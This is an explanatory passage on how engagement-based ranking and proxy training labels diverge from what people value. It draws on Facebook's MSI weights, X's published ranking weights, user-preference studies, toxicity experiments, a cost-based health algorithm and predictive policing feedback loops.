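| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly words). A share or message was significant if it had that many tokens or included a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP to an event earned 30 points, while Metz reports 15.) Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

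On this scale, a post with 100 likes earns 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 10 heated comments earns 310 (10 × 1 + 10 × 30). "You are wrong about this" has five words, so it earns 30 points, the same as five words of congratulation. The closeness multiplier gave some protection against arguments between strangers, but none against arguments between friends or relatives. If strangers had left all the likes and comments on the second post, it would have earned 93 points, slightly less than the 100 points for 100 likes from friends.

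Facebook arranged the feed to produce as many of these points as possible, and it also used them as a goal for staff and a measure of how well the change was working. If the interactions became nastier but their number did not fall, the points would not show it, and staff would have to find out some other way.

### Outrage, reshares and the "angry" reaction

The change did well on the company's own metrics. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz cites, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds both rose. The figures for time spent may cover different things, since the feed is only part of Facebook.

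Users also benefited in some ways. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and people found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But the effects varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions.

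Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Publishers noticed a change in which posts did well. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post on things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have scored 480,000 points before any adjustment for closeness. Peretti wrote that the ranking was not rewarding content that led to meaningful interaction, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

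BuzzFeed had a stake in its complaint, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. (Breitbart lost 46%.) But a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is only a correlation, since a divisive story may attract both clicks and negative comments. Either way, a publisher studying its own traffic would conclude that divisive stories get more clicks.

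Political parties described their reaction more openly. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

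These accounts are good evidence that campaigners believed the new ranking rewarded attacks, but weaker evidence of how much it changed politics. The Polish figure is a single team's estimate, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan separatism, which could have increased insults under any ranking.

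Facebook staff traced part of the problem to reshares, where they found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent". One component of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore gain points from people with no connection to its author, although the policy was meant to favour friends and family. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

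Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed going further. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she added. Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for healthier use, but a drop in MSI was now a reason to reject a change meant to make use healthier. In August 2021, the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said Facebook had come to feel that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

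Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook counted every reaction emoji, including "angry", as five likes because choosing one takes more effort. One employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

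Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" to 1.5 and later to zero, a change it planned for around October 2020. Staff also considered public relations when choosing zero, and had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. Data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, but were just as active. For this reaction, at least, Facebook had been accepting harm for no gain in activity. Nieman Lab gives no figures for these effects, but they are better evidence about the weights than the parties' complaints, because they followed a change to one known number.

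Another attempted fix failed because some scores were so high. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad, which normally moved the post far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that still put them at the top. Such extreme scores are some evidence that at least one real feed had the heavy tails that matter so much in theory, although nobody has published the distribution. They are also a reason why subtracting a penalty from the score or capping it may work where dividing it does not.

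Facebook disputed the larger conclusions. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone said, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Backstrom argued that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested it three times, at various strengths, before launch. Stone's point is fair, but Facebook's own researchers made a narrower claim, that the weights gave publishers and parties a reason to post outrage, and this could be true even if Facebook did not cause the divisions.

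### X publishes its weights

Outsiders know Facebook's numbers only from leaked documents, whereas X eventually released its own. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised new versions every four weeks. X's description, published in May, named all fifteen predicted actions, which also include quoting a post, clicking on it, visiting the author's profile, watching a video and sharing. It did not give the weights, so readers could tell that a predicted report lowered a post's score but not whether it mattered more than a predicted like.

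The weights became public on 13 August 2026. X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach and whether the system was fair, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. The new release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous code and included the parameters for weighting different signals, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relates from a TechCrunch report. Social Media Today gives the main weights:

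| Predicted action | Approximate weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains why one report does not cancel 468 likes, a figure many users reached by dividing 234 by 0.5. X's weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will act, whereas Facebook's points counted past interactions. If the model gives a viewer a 0.1% chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points for that viewer, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. The formula does not lower the post's score for anyone else, although reports may still affect moderation or the model's later training. According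 to a comment in the code, the weights also take account of how often people perform each action. This is partly why reports, which are rare, have such a large weight.

X also adjusts a post's score after applying the weights. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, so these posts need a score a third higher before this adjustment to rank level with an original post from a followed account. Replies and reposts from followed accounts are also multiplied by 0.75. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps about 44%. Each of these multipliers is a decision about what the feed should contain, although none of them is a prediction.

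404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users from autumn 2024, which found that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the reply prediction had indeed been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said that X had since given the prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

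Bier published no data for that reduction, and the multiple does not match the code. When the viewer and the poster follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts, a fourfold increase to 20. With a 2% chance of a reply, such a post gains 0.40 points from the reply term, compared with 0.10 for a stranger's post. The stranger's infuriating post loses no points, but friends' posts can now rank above it. Like Facebook in 2018, X tried to favour conversation between people who know each other. Its bonus applies only to the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's post that is unlikely to get one gains almost nothing.

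Published weights do not fully explain a feed. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions how much releasing part of the code clarifies when the role of X's Grok model in choosing posts is unclear. The weights set how much a predicted reply counts, but the trained model determines which posts get a high prediction. The weights also go out of date. Twitter had published weights once before, in 2023, and had already updated them by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* analysed them. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72 by 4 December 2026.

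The Knight Institute also pointed out that people could use published weights to game the ranking. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today was advising that the best way to reach more people on X was to "optimize for re-sharing". In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but the labels were switched off at first. By December the system was looking them up as it built each feed. According to X's description, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but the public code is missing one of the switches that would confirm it.

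## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

YouTube, Facebook and X changed which actions their feeds rewarded, but they kept ranking content largely by what people do. Ranking this way treats behaviour as evidence of *revealed preferences*, the wants that a person's choices suggest. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. If the two usually agreed, a platform could learn what users value by watching what they do.

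*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may make things worse, because the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. Platforms are in the host's position. Even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could harm them by assuming they enjoy whatever they consume.

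### Two selves in one session

One model describes each user as two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, while a reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. In this model, the reflective self's preferences are what the person really wants.

The user sees one item after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average and takes time the user could spend on something else worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can leave only when the latest item fails to hook the impulsive self. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness".

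A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps scrolling, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both are zero. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

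| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure the number of items in a session but not their value to the user. Sessions of 19 and 20 items look almost the same in its data, although one is worth 1 to the user and the other 20.

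The last row shows why users may suddenly quit. As the content gets more moreish, sessions grow longer until a visit is no longer worth it, and the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of zero. They suggest this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often heavy users. The model assumes that users know how their visits turn out on average, and it leaves out habit, so real users might take longer to leave. People also differ in what else they could be doing, so a platform would probably lose them gradually.

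Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.90. Net value then peaks at about 14.7, with sessions of about 12 items. Session length peaks at about 30 items, when net value has fallen to zero. A platform that raised engagement would help its users at first and harm them later, while its engagement figures rose throughout.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per item, or both. Ranking by watch time can encourage the second problem, for example by favouring a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Maximising engagement comes close to the best result for users if none of the available content is very moreish and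 all of it is about equally valuable.

### When a click hides how much someone cares

Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is worth most to them at that moment. The platform offers two items at a time, and the user picks one or takes an outside option, such as doing something else.

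Popular items appeal moderately to everyone. Niche items have a value of −1 for most users but are worth a great deal to a small share of fans, f, who value them at (1 − f)/f. If 1% of users are fans, each fan values a niche item at 99. The outside option has an average value of zero, and every option's value also varies at random from one occasion to the next. If the two items on offer have average values V₁ and V₂, then

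$$P(\text{engagement}) = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}, \qquad \text{expected value} = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

Two popular items with an average value of 1 give an 84% chance of engagement and an expected value of about 1.9. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises a fan's expected value to about 99, but the chance of engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points, to 100%. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never identifies the fans.

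Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that offers one item of each kind until a user's choices suggest that the user is not a fan. The result depends on how much weight the platform gives to each later interaction relative to the one before:

| Weight on the next interaction | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
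| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can greatly increase the value users get while losing almost no engagement. But this result describes the limiting case in which fans of niche items are extremely rare and gain enormously from them. Most users get slightly less value while the platform is experimenting, and nothing in return. In simulations with less extreme assumptions, a simpler policy with no prior information about users' tastes also produced large gains with little loss of engagement, provided that few users liked the niche items and the platform was patient.

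### Twitter users judge their own feeds

Both models show how people's behaviour could differ from what they value, but neither measures whether it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed.

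Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning, whether it was hostile to their political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

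The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings that chronological tweets received.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
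| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues found that readers of Twitter's ranked tweets felt more of every emotion measured, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranking by whether users came back. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers.

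The last two rows bear most directly on what users want. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so their answers are not evidence against engagement ranking as a whole. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Because the chronological feed shows recent posts from accounts users follow, it is also harder to attribute the extra anger in the ranked feed to their choice of whom to follow. The comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from that choice, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

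The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, with less hostility between the two sides. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

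This part of the study was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have held few of the civil tweets from political opponents that readers would have welcomed. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study captured their feeds at a single point in time, so it cannot show lasting effects on attitudes.

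### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured how people behaved when toxic text was hidden from them. It followed 742 desktop users, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements in July 2022. After two weeks of observation, a browser extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them, who were not told, while the other 351 still saw everything. The extension hid text if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion.

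Over six weeks, the extension hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. An engagement index that included time, reactions, posts and clicks fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and users saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

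In *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the economist Tom Cunningham doubted an early draft's finding that hiding 7% of posts reduced Facebook content consumption by 20%. The drop seemed far too large to him, and he suspected that the groups had lost different kinds of participants. The 2025 version reports that 10.6% of participants dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups. No group had a similar number of harmless posts hidden, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of removing toxic posts from the effect of removing posts in general.

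A second experiment, with 4,120 people, supports the link with toxicity. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, but profanity made no significant difference. People found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version and the hateful one less so. Toxic posts can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not see them, though this depends on the kind of toxicity. The abstract of the May 2026 revision by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues mentions curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

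Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful posts if they lead users to spend more time on it. This incentive disappears if the platform is funded by subscriptions and users do not value it more because others are on it, since harmful posts reduce what people will pay.

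Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive discussion. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. Use could still have fallen, because people can enjoy a platform as much while using it less.

But hiding toxic posts may also harm users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension with 664 people and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD over six weeks. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. Among the possible causes, the clearest change was an increase in loneliness, perhaps because the filter also hid posts from friends and political allies. If hiding toxic posts makes people use social media less and feel worse, using it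 less doesn't prove that they are better off.

### Quality and predicted engagement

Platforms also score posts for *quality*, using ratings or signals that do not depend on the viewer, such as whether a headline misleads or a website is full of ads. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, many participants said that quality and predicted engagement were often negatively related, especially for political and health content. A 2019 analysis inside Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's measure. Another found that users were more likely to consider posts "bad for the world" if the posts had very high reach.

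Cunningham compares relying on engagement to buying apples on looks alone. A click depends on how a post first appears, which is enough to judge a joke but a poor way to judge a factual claim. Honest publishers choose their most appealing headline from those that are true, while dishonest ones can choose any headline, so the most appealing headlines will be false more often than average, even if readers have no special liking for falsehood.

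The data can exaggerate the negative relationship between quality and engagement. Suppose the two were unrelated, and a feed showed only posts that did well on at least one of them. Every low-quality post in the feed would be highly engaging, so quality and engagement would look negatively related among the posts users saw. Workshop participants knew of this problem but thought there was often enough evidence that the negative relationship was real.

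Ranked feeds sometimes show less untrustworthy or abusive content than chronological ones, though. Among users given chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. But the ordinary feeds used measures of quality as well as engagement, so these results don't show that engagement favours quality.

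Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship. Low-quality posts tend to drive users away in the long run, but sensitive posts often keep them coming back. Platforms have also been disappointed to find that users say fairly positive things about sensitive posts.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Some engineers argue that people reveal their preferences through engagement and that it is paternalistic for a platform to judge quality for them. People give up nothing when they answer a survey, and their answers may describe the person they would like to be, whereas they give up time for other things when they spend an hour on a feed.

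Survey answers have faults too. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. Most people give a four or a five on five-point scales, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most such questions closely follow engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative". Platforms also try several wordings and keep the one whose answers best match their existing measures of bad content. A platform that chose its survey question this way would learn more about which wording supports its policy than about what users want.

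The best behavioural evidence for engagement ranking is that people return to feeds that use it. Cunningham puts the long-term gain in daily users over chronological feeds at between 1% and 9%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of what people want than scrolling is. But returning shows only that a visit seems better than staying away. In the table of sessions, the user still opens the app when a session is worth 1, although less moreish content would make it worth 10. People may also arrive through a friend's link, without first deciding to spend time on the platform.

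The answers in the Twitter audit do not look especially idealised either. People trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to remove their opponents' tweets and keep tweets attacking those opponents. The respondents also did not object to the algorithm's choices in general, since they rated its tweets slightly higher overall. People may still understate their appetite for political anger, but that cannot easily explain the whole pattern.

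Behaviour and survey answers are both proxies for what people want, and they fail in different ways. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) therefore treat value as something that can't be observed directly and that each signal measures imperfectly. They ask designers to define value before working out how likes and clicks relate to it, and they applied the method to millions of Twitter users.

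Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to check whether engagement with a particular kind of content is a good guide to what people want. If users report less satisfaction after very long sessions, the content is probably moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed, or show a reminder to take a break and see how many leave immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regretted time the target, because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

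## How training data build the gap in

A prediction model learns from past records. Each record pairs some information with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. In a feed, the information might be a post and a user's history, and the label might be whether the user clicked. A model can predict its labels accurately and still serve its operator's goal badly, either because the label stands for the wrong thing or because the system determined what got into the records.

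### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that one of the most widely used was biased against Black patients. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital.

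The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

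The cause was the label. The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost and H the state of a patient's health, then

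$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{white}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] \neq \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Both statements can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. More data or a more accurate model would not have helped, because an accurate prediction of cost reproduces the difference in spending.

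Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for that difference. Poverty is more common among Black patients, and even insured patients who are poor may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Trust and the behaviour of doctors probably matter too. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Total cost is a questionable label even for an operator that cares only about its budget. The programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on some other kinds of care, such as home health assistance. Cost was still an understandable choice, because the programmes aim partly to save money and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost.

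To test other labels, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
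| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three would do reasonably well in an ordinary test of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row of the table to the last. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, which can't be known in advance, so the last row of the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

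Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84% in testing, to 7,758. The new label was still awaiting release when the study came out.

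### Users can click only on what they see

A recommender's records depend heavily on what it showed users, whereas the algorithm's own decisions were not the main problem in the hospital's records. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists *exposure bias* among the common faults in such data. A user who has not clicked on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it, and the record looks the same either way.

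*Position bias* is users' tendency to give more attention to items near the top of a list, whether or not those items suit them best. In one common approximation, the attention an item gets is proportional to $n^{-0.8}$, where n is its position, so the tenth item gets about 16% as much as the first. Ranking items by even a perfectly accurate score can therefore turn a tiny difference in merit into a large difference in clicks.

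Together with retraining, these biases can turn a tiny difference into a large lead. Suppose that two articles are equally good, and readers click on each article half the times they see it. One starts with 11 clicks and the other with 10. The system always shows the article with more clicks. After 100 views, the leader has gained about 50 clicks and the other none, so the totals are about 61 and 10. If the system had chosen at random each time, the totals would be about 36 and 35.

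Ranking by the share of views that end in a click would stop the score from growing indefinitely, but it might not correct the order. If each article had started with 21 views, their click rates would be 52% and 48%. After another 100 views, the leader's rate would be about 50%, still above 48%, so the system would keep showing the leader and never gather evidence that the other article is just as good, or even better.

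### What happens when a recommender keeps retraining

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, new items appeared and each user chose one item, influenced by taste and by the order of the recommendations. The study compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that ordered them by how much each user would enjoy them.

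To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two users have each read ten articles and have five in common, their overlap score is 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often get the same recommendations. The test was therefore whether a recommender produced more overlap than the ideal one.

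When Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained the systems at every step, all four ordinary recommenders raised the overlap between these users' choices above the ideal level, and it kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. In a real service, these might be people with unusual tastes, whom a model built on common patterns describes poorly.

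The loop also distorts tests. Developers often test a new recommender by checking whether it would have predicted users' past choices. Those users chose partly from what the old recommender showed them, so the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues warn that this affects academic research too, because many studies use public data from MovieLens, a film site that makes its own recommendations.

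Tastes may also shift as people react to what they see. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item, μ, changes by a small amount δ each time the system shows it:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if not} \end{cases} \qquad P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_t}}$$

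If δ is positive, a user with μ above zero clicks more than half the time, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. If μ is below zero, interest tends to fall. They call the process *degenerate* if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever, in which case the recommender controls only how fast it happens.

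In their simulations, with 100 items shown five at a time, more accurate systems made users' interests drift faster. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the favourites caused faster drift than two standard methods that had to learn those interests by trial. Showing items at random caused the slowest drift. In every system except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the items shown quickly narrowed to about five.

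Adding a little randomness to the fully informed system sped up the drift, because it helped the system find the items that raised the user's interest fastest. Larger amounts slowed it. The best remedy was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no one item was shown indefinitely. These results depend on the assumption that clicking strengthens interest without limit. Real people get bored, so the model is better evidence about which designs speed up a feedback loop than about how far anyone's tastes will move.

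### Police find crime where they patrol

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known vendors, published its basic formula. For each small area n, the predicted rate of crime at time t is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

μₙ is the area's usual rate, and each crime recorded there at a time tᵢ adds an amount that shrinks over time. The formula does not use race, and PredPol said this eliminated the risk of civil rights violations. But it uses recorded crimes, and police are more likely to record a crime in a place they visit often.

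Kristian Lum, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac tested the formula on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, as summarised in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). For comparison, they used a national health survey and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use appeared to be widespread, but the formula would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of the crimes. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) reports that Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

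Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming a 20% chance that officers would find additional crimes in a targeted area on a given day. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the areas it had already selected.

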